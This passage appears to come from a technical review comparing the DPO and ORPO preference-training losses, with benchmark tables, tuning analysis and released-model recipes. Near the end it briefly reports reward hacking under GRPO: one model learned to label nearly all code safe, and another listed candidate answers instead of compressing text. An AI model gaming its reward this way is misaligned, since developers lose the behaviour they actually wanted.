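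Answer length doesn't explain ORPO's win on Arena-Hard, where its answers were only 2% longer than DPO's in this setting. On AlpacaEval 2 they were 12% longer, which is probably why the two methods tie on the raw win rate and DPO leads after the length correction. The paper doesn't explain the Arena-Hard result, but the difference between the benchmarks is a good reason not to rank the losses on one test.

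Meng and colleagues state that they started ORPO from the same SFT models as the other methods, and that this worked better than starting from the base models. They kept ORPO's SFT term, so ORPO continued to train the models to imitate the chosen answers after a full SFT stage.

The Mistral-Base row is almost certainly an exception. Its ORPO model has the same raw win rate (12.2%) and GPT-4 MT-Bench score (7.3) as Mistral-ORPO-β. It also scored 63.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the SFT model it supposedly started from scored 60.1% and no other method exceeded 60.9%. It looks very much like the model Hong and colleagues released, which they trained directly from the base model. If so, this row compares two-stage DPO with one-stage ORPO on slightly different data. The two nearly tie on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO wins on Arena-Hard.

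SimPO, a third method, had the best length-controlled win rate in all four settings. However, it was Meng and colleagues' own method, and they tried up to 48 hyperparameter combinations for it, compared with 12 for DPO and 16 for ORPO. These are good reasons to be careful about SimPO's lead. These concerns matter less for the order of DPO and ORPO, since neither was their own method.

ORPO's learning rate may nevertheless have been too low. The search stopped at 1e-6, and Gorbatovski and colleagues later found that a two-stage version of ORPO did best at that rate, the highest they tried. Under-training would be consistent with the Llama-3-Instruct results, where ORPO hardly improved on the starting model. Using ArmoRM instead of PairRM to label the preference data narrowed the gap on Llama-3-Instruct, but most of it remained. DPO still led by 10.1 points on length-controlled win rate, and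 by 35.2% to 28.2% on Arena-Hard.

Later papers can make these results look better confirmed than they are. In *SimPER*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed another loss without a reference model and listed scores for DPO, but not ORPO, in the same four settings. Their AlpacaEval 2 figures for DPO all match the earlier table to the decimal, so they almost certainly reused it. They also list a score of 35.25% for DPO on Mistral-Instruct on the maths test GSM8K. In the original paper, that is SimPO's score, and DPO's is 40.33%. Three neighbouring figures in the row also match SimPO's. Comparing the 35.25% with ORPO's 36.85% would wrongly suggest that ORPO beat DPO at maths in this setting, the only one where it scored lower.

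### Maths and other skills

On GSM8K, the order of the two losses is nearly the reverse of their order in chat.

| Setting | Before preference training | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1% | 21.8% | 42.2% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5% | 40.3% | 36.9% |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3% | 38.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 68.7% | 49.8% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 68.7% | 54.5% | 66.7% |

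Meng and colleagues treat ORPO as the exception to a general decline in maths and credit its SFT term for this. That is a little generous, because ORPO also lost about four points in both Instruct settings with the original labels. The Mistral-Base row is weaker evidence, because the ORPO model there probably never went through the SFT stage that produced the 28.1%. The two Llama-3 settings are better evidence, and in both ORPO finished more than 11 points ahead of DPO.

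ORPO's advantage in maths doesn't extend to other skills. Meng and colleagues tested the models on five more benchmarks, covering knowledge, science questions, common sense and truthfulness. Averaged over those five, DPO and ORPO were within 0.4 points of each other in the Base settings, and DPO was ahead by 1.2 points on Mistral-Instruct and 1.7 on Llama-3-Instruct. When maths is included, ORPO has the higher overall average in three of the four settings, which could make a difference in arithmetic look like a general one.

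### Why the two papers disagree

The ORPO and SimPO papers report largely consistent results on Mistral-7B. If both evaluated the same ORPO model, only the comparison model changed, from Zephyr β (10.99%) in the ORPO paper to a newly trained DPO model (12.5%) in the SimPO paper. ORPO scored 12.2%, and its gap from each is no larger than the noise.

The main conflict in the results is that ORPO beat DPO on Phi-2 and OPT-1.3B, while DPO beat ORPO on Llama-3. Much of this probably comes from how well each team tuned DPO. Hong and colleagues used one high learning rate for every model, while Meng and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and β in each setting.

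The starting model also differed. The Llama-3 model could already answer requests, so ORPO's SFT term had less to add and may even have hurt its results. When Meng and colleagues added an SFT term to SimPO on Llama-3-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%, although the GSM8K score rose from 55.7% to 64.1%.

The ORPO paper therefore supports ORPO as a short route from a base model to a decent chat model, but not the claim that its loss is better than well-tuned DPO. The SimPO paper supports DPO for chat quality when a good SFT or instruction-tuned model is already available, though the evidence is firm on Llama-3 and mixed on Mistral. It also gives a reason to prefer ORPO, or at least to test carefully, when the model must keep its maths ability. Neither paper shows how one-stage ORPO would have done on Llama-3, because Meng and colleagues say their runs from base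 models did worse but give no figures for them.

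## Controlled comparisons that give both losses the same training stages

Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech (February 2025, revised version published at ICML 2026) compared ORPO with DPO on a Llama-3 model. In its original one-stage form, ORPO did much worse than DPO. When they ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first and then trained on the odds-ratio term alone, ORPO did about as well as DPO.

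### Two changes to ORPO

Their first change was to split the training in two. The model goes through ordinary SFT, and the second stage then drops the SFT term, since the odds-ratio loss already contains a copy of it. Their other change was to put a factor β inside the logistic function, where DPO has one:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{OR}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

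With β at 1, this is the original odds-ratio term. A smaller β keeps more gradient weight on pairs that the model already ranks correctly. If a pair's log odds ratio is 3, the weight on its gradient is 0.05 when β is 1, 0.18 when β is 0.5 and 0.35 when β is 0.2.

One of the paper's theorems, that β never changes the direction of the gradient, is true only for a single pair, where β affects just the size of the update. In a batch, β also changes how much each pair counts relative to the others, which changes the direction of the combined gradient. This reweighting probably accounts for most of β's effect, because Adam largely cancels changes in the gradient's overall size.

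Dropping the SFT term makes ORPO's updates much more like DPO's. For the pair with answers of 20 and 30 tokens, the upward push on each chosen token was 3.8 times the downward push on each rejected token with the SFT term included and λ at 1.0. Without the SFT term the ratio is 1.6, and in DPO it is 1. ORPO without the SFT term still saves memory because it needs no reference model, but it is no longer a one-stage method.

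### The same data with and without a separate SFT stage

Gorbatovski and colleagues first compared the methods on Llama-3.1-8B, using only UltraFeedback so that no method saw extra data. The two-stage runs had one epoch of SFT on the chosen answers, then one epoch of preference training. One-stage ORPO could train for one or two epochs, which gave it a similar budget, and the hyperparameter search covered three learning rates and four values of λ. The first two rows of the table include the SFT term, but the third does not.

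| Starting model | Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ORPO, original | 14.8% | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| SFT | ORPO, original | 13.4% | 9.3% | 7.7% |
| SFT | Odds-ratio term alone | 24.1% | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| SFT | DPO | 23.4% | 20.0% | 17.5% |

The standard deviations of the length-controlled win rates are between 0.7 and 0.9 points, so the odds-ratio term and DPO are tied on that measure. DPO leads by 2.2 points on both other measures, but the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. The length correction helps the odds-ratio model more, which suggests its answers were shorter than DPO's.

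Original ORPO is about nine points behind both when it starts from the base model, and ten or eleven points behind when it starts from the SFT model. A separate SFT stage therefore doesn't improve ORPO by itself. The gain comes from removing the SFT term after that stage. A plausible reason is that the model has already learned to imitate the chosen answers, and further imitation takes up most of each update without helping it tell good answers from bad.

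The search may have slightly understated how well the original recipe can perform. One-stage ORPO did best at the highest learning rate and the highest λ that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried, and the version that kept its SFT term after a separate SFT stage also did best at the top of its range, so better settings may lie outside the search. But they would have to add nine points to close the gap, which seems unlikely.

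In these results, the odds-ratio score performs as well as DPO's score when both methods use the same training stages. But the results count against the ORPO paper's recipe, which was promoted as a way to replace two stages with one.

### How much β adds

The remaining chat experiments gave every method a longer SFT stage, on all of UltraChat, before one epoch of preference training on UltraFeedback. In this setting, tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate of two-stage ORPO on Llama-3.1-8B by 3.46 points, to 28.25%. In a separate experiment on Reddit summaries with Llama-3.2-3B, tuning β raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points, to 90.2%.

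An older and much larger figure is also in circulation. In the abstract of May 2025, Gorbatovski and colleagues gave ORPO's gain from β as 13.45 points. That number equals the tuned score of 28.25% minus the 14.8% of one-stage ORPO, so it covers everything that changed between the two runs, including the SFT data. It breaks down as follows:

| Change | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
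| Separate SFT stage, then the odds-ratio term alone | 9.3 points |
| SFT on UltraChat instead of the chosen UltraFeedback answers | About 0.7 points |
| Tuning β | 3.46 points |

Most of the improvement therefore comes from separating the stages. Even the 3.46 points attributed to tuning β are probably a slight overestimate, because the tuned model is the best of 24 runs and the model with β at 1 is the best of only four, with both selected on the same benchmark used for the final score.

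### Scores after tuning both methods

The next table gives the best result for each method after the full search. GPT-4o judged the Reddit summaries against reference summaries for 500 posts. Kimi K2.5, a 2026 model from Moonshot AI, judged the MT-Bench answers, so those scores are not comparable with scores from GPT-4.

| Model and test | SFT only | DPO | Two-stage ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Reddit summaries | 35.6% | 91.2% | 90.2% |
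| Llama-3.2-3B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 5.02% | 11.43% | 10.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MT-Bench | 3.33 | 3.81 | 3.67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 10.27% | 26.82% | 28.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | 2.6% | 19.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 4.14 | 5.31 | 5.52 |

DPO scores slightly higher in all three rows for the smaller model, and ORPO scores slightly higher in all three for the larger one. None of the gaps is large enough to trust. The one-point gap on Reddit summaries is a difference of five posts, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap.

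DPO and ORPO were also close on Mistral-7B. Their length-controlled win rates both fell between the 22.5% of Cal-DPO, another DPO variant, and the 24.5% of IPO, which scored highest, so they differed by at most about two points. On Arena-Hard, SimPO scored highest, with 22.3% against IPO's 15.9%.

ORPO's best score on Llama-3.1-8B depends more on finding the right settings than DPO's does. ORPO's top three runs averaged 25.67%, and DPO's averaged 26.16%. Without the best run, the other two averaged 24.4% for ORPO and 25.8% for DPO. On the 3-billion-parameter model, DPO's top three runs also had the higher average, at 11.17% compared with 10.04% for ORPO. Across the whole search, Gorbatovski and colleagues also observed that methods with a reference model were more stable and less likely to deteriorate at bad settings, although their peak scores were no higher.

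The search also covered more combinations of β and learning rate for ORPO than for DPO, with 24 versus 18 on the Llama models and 44 versus 24 on Mistral-7B. Someone who can do only a handful of runs should therefore expect slightly lower scores from two-stage ORPO than its best results.

Starting with a smaller model can reduce the work of tuning. For each method, the relationship between quality and the ratio of learning rate to β shifted only slightly between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so a search on the small model should at least show which range of ratios to try on the large one.

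### Mathematics without a judge

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared the methods on maths problems, where a program can check the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on worked solutions from the UltraInteract dataset, with 78,080 examples for SFT and 52,864 preference pairs. Each score is the average share of correct solutions across 8 samples per problem, or 32 for the small AIME sets.

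| Test | 7B, DPO | 7B, ORPO | 14B, DPO | 14B, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.0% | 83.0% | 87.3% | 86.9% |
| MATH500 | 50.1% | 48.8% | 54.7% | 55.0% |
| AMC23 | 26.4% | 26.4% | 27.6% | 28.8% |
| MinervaMath | 19.7% | 17.6% | 23.7% | 22.3% |
| AIME24 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| AIME25 | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Mean | 30.2% | 29.7% | 32.8% | 32.8% |

The SFT models averaged 22.2% and 24.0%, so DPO and ORPO each added about eight points. The two methods differ consistently only on MinervaMath, where DPO's lead at both model sizes is larger than the variation between random seeds. One test out of six is too little evidence to prefer DPO for all mathematical work.

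In the SimPO paper, models trained on chat data kept more of their maths ability with ORPO than with DPO. The Qwen results don't contradict this, because those models were trained on maths, but they also don't show that two-stage ORPO would keep the advantage. If the SFT term protected maths ability in the earlier experiments, a version of ORPO without that term may not protect it.

On maths, ORPO's best values of β were 0.001 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.005 for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 0.2 to 0.7 in the chat and summary experiments. A search for β on a new task should therefore cover several orders of magnitude. At 0.001, a pair with a log odds ratio of 10 still has a weight of 0.4975, so training treats practically every pair equally. DPO's best values on maths, 0.1 and 0.05, were higher than its best values for UltraFeedback.

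### How much SFT data the methods need

A separate SFT stage would be a serious drawback if it had to be large. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested how much data it needs by running SFT on different fractions of UltraChat and then applying each preference method. All the methods levelled off at around 10% of the data, or about 21,000 conversations, where they reached at least 95% of the scores they got with the full dataset. Most of the benefit came within the first 5% to 10%.

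This removes most of one-stage ORPO's saving in computation. In the units used earlier, SFT on 10% of UltraChat takes about 1 unit per preference pair. With one epoch of preference training, the total is 7 units for two-stage ORPO and 9 for DPO, compared with 6 for one epoch of one-stage ORPO or 12 for two. Two-stage training still needs SFT data, but the first comparison shows that the chosen answers from the preference pairs can serve as that data.

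When the SFT stage used between 1% and 5% of UltraChat, DPO and IPO did better than ORPO. Both use a reference model, which may help by limiting how far a half-trained model changes. At 3%, or about 6,200 conversations, ORPO even fell behind ASFT, a related method that was otherwise the weakest in most of the chat comparisons. Gorbatovski and colleagues don't explain why. It may be because the odds-ratio term hardly depends on how likely the chosen answer is, so it does little for a model that has not yet learned to write such answers. ASFT directly rewards making the chosen answer more probable. DPO is therefore safer than ORPO after a very short SFT stage.

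### Comparing the answers or scoring each one alone

The study's main claim concerns a different distinction, between pairwise and pointwise preference losses. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, while a pointwise loss has a separate term for each score. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and two-stage ORPO) and four pointwise losses (ASFT, Cal-DPO, NCA and APO-Zero).

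ASFT, short for aligned supervised fine-tuning, is the most useful comparison because it uses the same log odds as ORPO:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\beta}_{\mathrm{ASFT}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\mathrm{odds}(y_w\mid x)\big)-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\log\mathrm{odds}(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

For the wine-stain pair with β at 1, ORPO's odds-ratio loss is 0.525 and the ASFT loss is 1.51. If the log odds of both answers rise by 0.1, the difference between them doesn't change, so ORPO's loss stays the same, but the ASFT loss falls to 1.46. The ASFT loss therefore favours raising both log odds here, even though this doesn't widen the gap between the good answer and the poor one.

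On Llama-3.1-8B, all four pairwise methods beat all four pointwise ones on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. Eight methods can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways, so this separation would have a probability of 1 in 70 if being pairwise or pointwise made no difference. Mistral-7B showed the same split on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. On Llama-3.2-3B the evidence was mixed, and on Reddit summaries almost every method won more than 90% of the time.

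The cleanest evidence comes from comparisons that keep the score fixed and vary whether the loss is pairwise. On Llama-3.1-8B, ORPO, the pairwise version, beat ASFT by 28.25% to 20.82%. On the maths tests with Qwen2.5-14B, it led by 32.8% to 30.8%, and the pairwise version also did better with two further scores taken from other papers. At 7 billion parameters, the pairwise version still led in these comparisons, but by less than a point.

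Gorbatovski and colleagues propose that pointwise training wastes part of what the model can learn. Some prompts have higher average scores than others across their possible answers. A pointwise loss makes the model correct these averages as well as rank the answers, while a pairwise loss ignores them. The model can do both on an easy task and learns little with either loss on a very hard one, so the difference between the losses should be largest on tasks of intermediate difficulty. Their plain-language summary for ICML includes this qualification when stating the finding.

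They illustrated the idea with a toy problem in which every prompt and answer was a single number. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to the scores of both answers, so the same answer was still better, and then trained tiny neural networks to rank the answers. Without this addition, pairwise and pointwise losses did equally well. With it, the pairwise losses did clearly better in networks with three hidden units, but the gap closed in networks with more than four. On real data, the average score varied more between prompts after pairwise training of Llama-3.1-8B, as the explanation predicts, but the results for the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed.

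The explanation is plausible but hard to test, because there is no independent measure of which tasks are of medium difficulty. Gorbatovski and colleagues place Reddit summaries at the easy end and chat training of the 3-billion-parameter model at the hard end after seeing that the two kinds of loss scored alike on both. They also prove that, with the same score, both kinds push the model in the same direction as β approaches zero. Any advantage for pairwise methods must then come from how each loss's push weakens at larger values of β. The toy problem doesn't test this because β is fixed at 1.

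The results support the conclusion that DPO's log-ratio and ORPO's log odds are about equally good, but not the broader one that the choice of score is secondary in general. One of the additional scores, based on a different form of KL divergence, averaged only 28.4% on Qwen2.5-14B in its pairwise version, while the pointwise methods ASFT, NCA, Cal-DPO and APO-Zero all reached about 31%. A bad score can evidently hurt performance more than a pointwise loss does.

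The distinction between pairwise and pointwise losses matters to the choice between DPO and ORPO mainly because of ORPO's SFT term. That term depends only on the chosen answer, so the original ORPO loss is partly pointwise and becomes fully pairwise only without it. A pairwise loss depends on the difference between the two answers' scores, not their general level, which allows likelihood displacement, where the chosen answer becomes less likely during training. Two-stage ORPO drops the SFT term that guarded against this, so tasks with few right answers need the same checks as under DPO.

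### Agreement with other studies

Other teams have confirmed parts of these results, though none of the comparisons below retests two-stage ORPO with a tuned β. Meng and colleagues had already found that ORPO with its SFT term trailed DPO by 6 points on Llama-3-8B after SFT on UltraChat. They also said that ORPO worked better starting from an SFT model than from the base model, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues found the base model slightly ahead, by 14.8% to 13.4%. The SFT data may explain the disagreement, because Meng and colleagues' SFT stage used new conversations from UltraChat, while the other study's used the same chosen answers that ORPO would train on again.

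Zhao and colleagues broke more than ten preference methods into seven components, searched for the ones that helped on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and built a new method from those. It includes length normalisation but leaves out the SFT loss, which fits the finding that the SFT term hurts a model that can already answer requests. Their analysis of ORPO also makes its tie with other pairwise methods less surprising. If the odds-ratio term is nearly a length-normalised DPO loss without a reference model, then two-stage ORPO closely resembles SimPO. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two scored 28.25% and 27.65% respectively.

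The studies disagree about IPO. Zhao and colleagues tuned DPO and IPO separately and found DPO better on AlpacaEval 2, as Hu and colleagues did. In the T-Tech experiments, IPO beat DPO on Llama-3.1-8B, 28.18% to 26.82%. Given this reversal, ORPO's lead of similar size over DPO on the same model is weak evidence that ORPO is better.

The closest comparable study, by Saeidi and colleagues in 2025, used a single model size and a fixed β and did not include ORPO, according to Gorbatovski and colleagues. Gorbatovski and colleagues limit their own conclusions to fixed sets of preference pairs that the trained model did not write. Meng and colleagues did train ORPO on on-policy pairs, but kept the SFT term in the loss. How the odds-ratio term alone would compare with DPO on such pairs is still an open question, which matters to anyone who starts from a released chat model.

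## Results on specialised tasks and use in released models

Four studies from 2025 and 2026 each used both DPO and ORPO to train models for one narrow task. DPO did better in two studies and ORPO in one, while the fourth did not rank them. None of the four published scores for both methods trained on the same data with equal tuning.

| Task | Starting model | Preference data | Tuning | Better method |
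|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding software vulnerabilities | Qwen3-4B after SFT | Drawn from 15,594 code samples, with different pairs for each method | Three values of β or λ, one learning rate | DPO |
| Emotional-support dialogue | Three chat models, 7 to 9 billion parameters | 423 dialogues, same pairs for both | β or λ set for each method, other settings taken from DPO | DPO |
| Mental-health classification | Not named | 189 interviews | Four text lengths, two types of adapter | ORPO |
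| Prompt compression | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with and without further SFT | Same pairs for both | Unclear | No ranking |

Three things might explain who won: how much SFT came first, who wrote the answers, and how small the dataset was.

### How much SFT came first

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Each test item pairs a flawed program with its patched version. The model has to explain the flaw in the first and recognise that it is gone from the second. Another model judges the explanation. The last row of the table is for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each training prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

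| Training | Both versions right, average attempt | Both right at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 34.6% |
| SFT, then ORPO | 15.1% | 36.2% |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.9% | 40.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 21.1% | 47.0% |

DPO raised the SFT model's average by two points, while ORPO barely raised it. The test has 985 pairs of programs, so each average has a standard error of up to 1.2 points. DPO's lead suggests that it works better on this task, but the lead could be partly due to chance.

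Which method scored higher depended on the length of the SFT stage. ORPO was ahead after one epoch of SFT, but going from one epoch to five raised DPO's score by a relative 34.9% and ORPO's by only 14.5%. If the scores in the table come from models given five epochs of SFT, the one-epoch scores were about 12.6% for DPO and 13.2% for ORPO. Li and colleagues conclude that DPO depends more than ORPO on a good SFT model. That is plausible, because ORPO's SFT term can make up for a short SFT stage and adds less after a long one.

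But the two methods also trained on different data. Li and colleagues describe sampling DPO's pairs from the SFT model itself, while DeepSeek-R1, a much larger teacher model, wrote ORPO's. If they sampled new pairs from each SFT checkpoint, longer SFT gave DPO better training data as well as a better starting point, while ORPO's data stayed the same. The experiment can't separate these effects.

Both methods received equal but limited tuning. Each used a learning rate of 1e-6, and 0.1 was the best of three values for both DPO's β and ORPO's λ. At that λ, ORPO is mostly SFT, and its training answers came from the same teacher that had supplied the SFT data. A gain of 0.2 points is about what one would expect from further SFT on similar data.

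### Who wrote the answers

DPO also outperformed ORPO when both methods used preference pairs from a stronger model. In *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter*, Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025) started with 100 conversations between a distressed person and a supporter. They used GPT-4o-mini to explore alternative replies at each turn and scored the results, which gave 423 dialogues with good and bad replies. The trained model has to choose a suitable strategy, such as reassurance or joint planning, and then write the reply.

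The main score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each strategy, then averages the results so rare strategies count as much as common ones. The SFT column shows results for a separate model trained only on the good replies.

| Model and training | SFT | ORPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 30.3 | 30.5 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 31.3 | 31.5 | 34.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, full | 21.7 | 22.2 | 28.8 |
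| Qwen-2.5-7B, LoRA | 21.5 | 22.5 | 23.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B, full | 32.5 | 34.8 | 35.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B, LoRA | 31.4 | 32.4 | 35.8 |

DPO scores higher than ORPO on macro-F1 in all six rows, by between 0.7 and 6.6 points. The study also measured weighted F1, bias towards favourite strategies, and word overlap with reference replies. With LoRA, DPO did better on all three measures for every model. With full fine-tuning, ORPO did better in six of the nine comparisons across these measures and models, so DPO's only consistent advantage there was on macro-F1.

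This comparison is fair on data but less so on settings. Zhao and colleagues adjusted β or λ for each method and otherwise kept the values they had used for DPO, including learning rates between 5e-7 and 1e-6. Those rates may have been too low for ORPO, especially in the LoRA runs, since adapters usually need higher rates. Tuning ORPO's settings separately might have narrowed the gap.

The prompt-compression study was better designed, but it doesn't settle the question. In *Cmprsr*, Zakazov, Sharipov and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to shorten long prompts for a more expensive model. They paired compressions by GPT-4.1-mini with compressions by the weaker GPT-4.1-nano, and kept a pair only if the GPT-4.1-mini version was closer in meaning to the original text. They ran both DPO and ORPO on these pairs, once from the original model and once after SFT.

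This is the like-for-like design that the other studies lack. However, the "base" starting model was the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, so the comparison does not test ORPO's original one-stage recipe. The tuning is also unclear, because the appendix still contains a drafting note about whether to mention tests of β. Zakazov and colleagues report that neither method beat their GRPO pipeline, but this does not show whether DPO or ORPO was better.

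### How small the dataset was

ORPO won only once, on the smallest dataset. *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026) used 189 recorded interviews to train models that sort people into four groups by signs of anxiety and depression. The table gives the mean macro-F1 (from 0 to 1) over four runs, with the best run in brackets. QLoRA is LoRA with the frozen weights stored in 4 bits. The rebalanced runs used training data adjusted to even out the four groups.

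| Training | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 0.196 (0.247) | 0.271 (0.318) |
| QLoRA | 0.190 (0.217) | 0.282 (0.317) |
| LoRA, rebalanced | 0.213 (0.249) | 0.329 (0.380) |
| QLoRA, rebalanced | 0.295 (0.349) | 0.304 (0.362) |

ORPO is ahead in every row, though barely in the last. One likely reason is that the answer is a single label, so ORPO's SFT term is ordinary classifier training and directly raises the probability of the correct label. DPO only trains the model to widen the gap between the correct label and one wrong label, and the probability it takes away can end up on either of the other two labels.

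This result deserves little weight because Arcan does not name the language model, the value of β or the number of pairs, or say whether DPO started from an SFT model. If it didn't, the comparison left out a stage that DPO normally needs. A third method, KTO, had a macro-recall of exactly 0.25 in its best runs, which is what a model gets by putting everyone in the same group. This suggests at least part of the preference training was badly set up.

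The test set may also include people from the training set. Each set has 97 people showing signs of anxiety and 89 showing signs of depression, and the percentages imply 142 people in each. That makes 284 people, but the corpus has only 189 interviews, so the two sets seem to contain different parts of the same people's interviews. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising individuals, and we don't know whether this helped one loss more than the other.

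Neither loss was clearly worth using for this task. BERT, a much smaller text classifier from 2018, scored 0.352 on the four groups, between the best DPO and ORPO runs. It beat both at detecting anxiety alone (0.720, against 0.644 for ORPO and 0.598 for DPO) and depression alone. An ordinary classifier is therefore a sensible first option when only a label is needed.

### No pattern holds across the tasks

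The length of the SFT stage is the best candidate for explaining which method does better on these tasks. It fits the general-purpose results, in which ORPO's SFT term was a disadvantage for a model that had already been through SFT. But only the vulnerability study varied the length, and the data may have changed at the same time. Dataset size does not predict which method does better, since DPO won with 423 dialogues and ORPO with 189 interviews. Neither does the source of the answers, since DPO won with pairs from its own SFT model in one study and with pairs from GPT-4o-mini in another.

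Changes to the data often mattered as much as the choice of loss. In the emotional-support study, replacing the carefully chosen bad replies with random ones lowered DPO's macro-F1 with LoRA by 2.7 points on Llama, 5.9 on Gemma and 0.3 on Qwen. The gaps between DPO and ORPO in the same settings were 3.0, 3.4 and 0.7 points, respectively. Rebalancing the mental-health data raised DPO's mean score with QLoRA by more than the original gap between the methods.

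The vulnerability study examined some earlier projects that had shown the teacher the correct answer and asked it to write an explanation. Models trained on such explanations learned to invent details that were not in the code. SFT on answers the teacher had worked out itself, filtered for correctness, scored about three times as high. Li and colleagues also retrained Qwen3-4B with two published methods that relied on supplied answers, R2Vul (which uses ORPO) and ReVD (which uses DPO). The resulting models scored 5.4% and 4.6%, below the untrained model's 7.5%.

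### Released models that used each loss

The largest well-documented ORPO release is Zephyr-ORPO-141B, which Hugging Face, the data company Argilla and the Korean university KAIST published in April 2024. They trained Mixtral-8x22B, a base model with 141 billion parameters, on about 7,000 preference pairs. According to the model card, this took 1.3 hours on 32 H100 GPUs, or about 42 GPU-hours. They said ORPO needs much less compute than DPO or PPO because it doesn't require an SFT stage. The release shows that one-stage ORPO can turn a very large base model into a usable chat model with little compute, but they did not release a DPO model trained on the same pairs for comparison.

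DPO has a longer record of use in large model families than ORPO. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes several rounds of SFT followed by DPO. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions. Meta added an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 to the DPO loss to keep the chosen answers from becoming less likely.

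The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, built *Tülu 3* (2024) by training Llama 3.1 base models with SFT, then length-normalised DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the model has solved a maths problem or followed a formatting instruction. Ai2 chose length-normalised DPO after comparing it with ordinary DPO, SimPO and PPO.

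*Olmo 3* (2025) follows the same three stages. For its reasoning models, Ai2 took the chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, because further SFT on the larger model's answers had stopped helping but training on the contrast between good and bad answers still helped. DPO is well suited to this use, but ORPO is not, because its SFT term would keep training the model to imitate the larger model's answers.

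### Where reinforcement learning comes in

In Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, reinforcement learning follows DPO, though Ai2 also released a version of Olmo 3 that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Other projects replace the preference stage with reinforcement learning. The final Cmprsr model went from SFT to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and so did OpenVul, which Li and colleagues released in 2026 with their vulnerability study.

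GRPO beat both DPO and ORPO in the two specialised studies that tried it, and in each study the reward measured what the developers wanted. In the compression study, the preference pairs favoured outputs close to the original text, while the GRPO reward also penalised any output over the requested length. When asked to keep half of a meeting transcript, the SFT model kept about 32% and the GRPO model 53%. Accuracy on questions about the transcript rose from 28% to 43%, partly because the GRPO model's version kept more of the text.

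The gains took more computation, with Li and colleagues reporting about 384 GPU-hours for GRPO and about 16 for all their SFT and preference training. Reinforcement learning also needs a reward that the model can't exploit. When Li and colleagues rewarded their model for naming the right type of vulnerability, it learned to call nearly all code safe. Zakazov and colleagues first rewarded compressions that let another model answer questions, and their model began listing possible answers instead of compressing the text. Models trained with DPO or ORPO can't exploit a reward in this way during training because they learn from fixed pairs, but they do inherit any faults in the labels.

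How much SFT to do first also depends on whether reinforcement learning will follow, because the best starting point for DPO may be a poor one for reinforcement learning. In the vulnerability study, DPO and ORPO kept improving with up to five epochs of SFT, but GRPO scored 9.1% lower in relative terms after five epochs than after three. The longer SFT stage had made the model's answers less varied, and GRPO can only reinforce answers that the model produces.

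### Why adoption is weak evidence

DPO's wider use is weak evidence that its loss is better. DPO appeared ten months before ORPO, so developers had working code and known settings for it first. Large developers also run an SFT stage anyway, to teach skills for which they have demonstrations but no preference pairs, so they gain little from ORPO's main advantage, which is removing the need for a separate SFT stage.

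The developers mostly justify their choices by comparison with methods other than ORPO. Meta compared DPO with PPO, and Ai2 compared its choices with SimPO, PPO and further SFT. Bielik's developers gave a reason for preferring DPO-Positive to plain DPO, but it doesn't bear on ORPO. When reinforcement learning is the last training stage, it also affects the released model's scores, and a small difference between two preference losses could easily disappear.

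Published recipes show that DPO works in pipelines with several stages and in models with up to 405 billion parameters, the size of the largest Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 models. There is much less evidence for ORPO at large scale, and it comes mainly from Zephyr-ORPO-141B.
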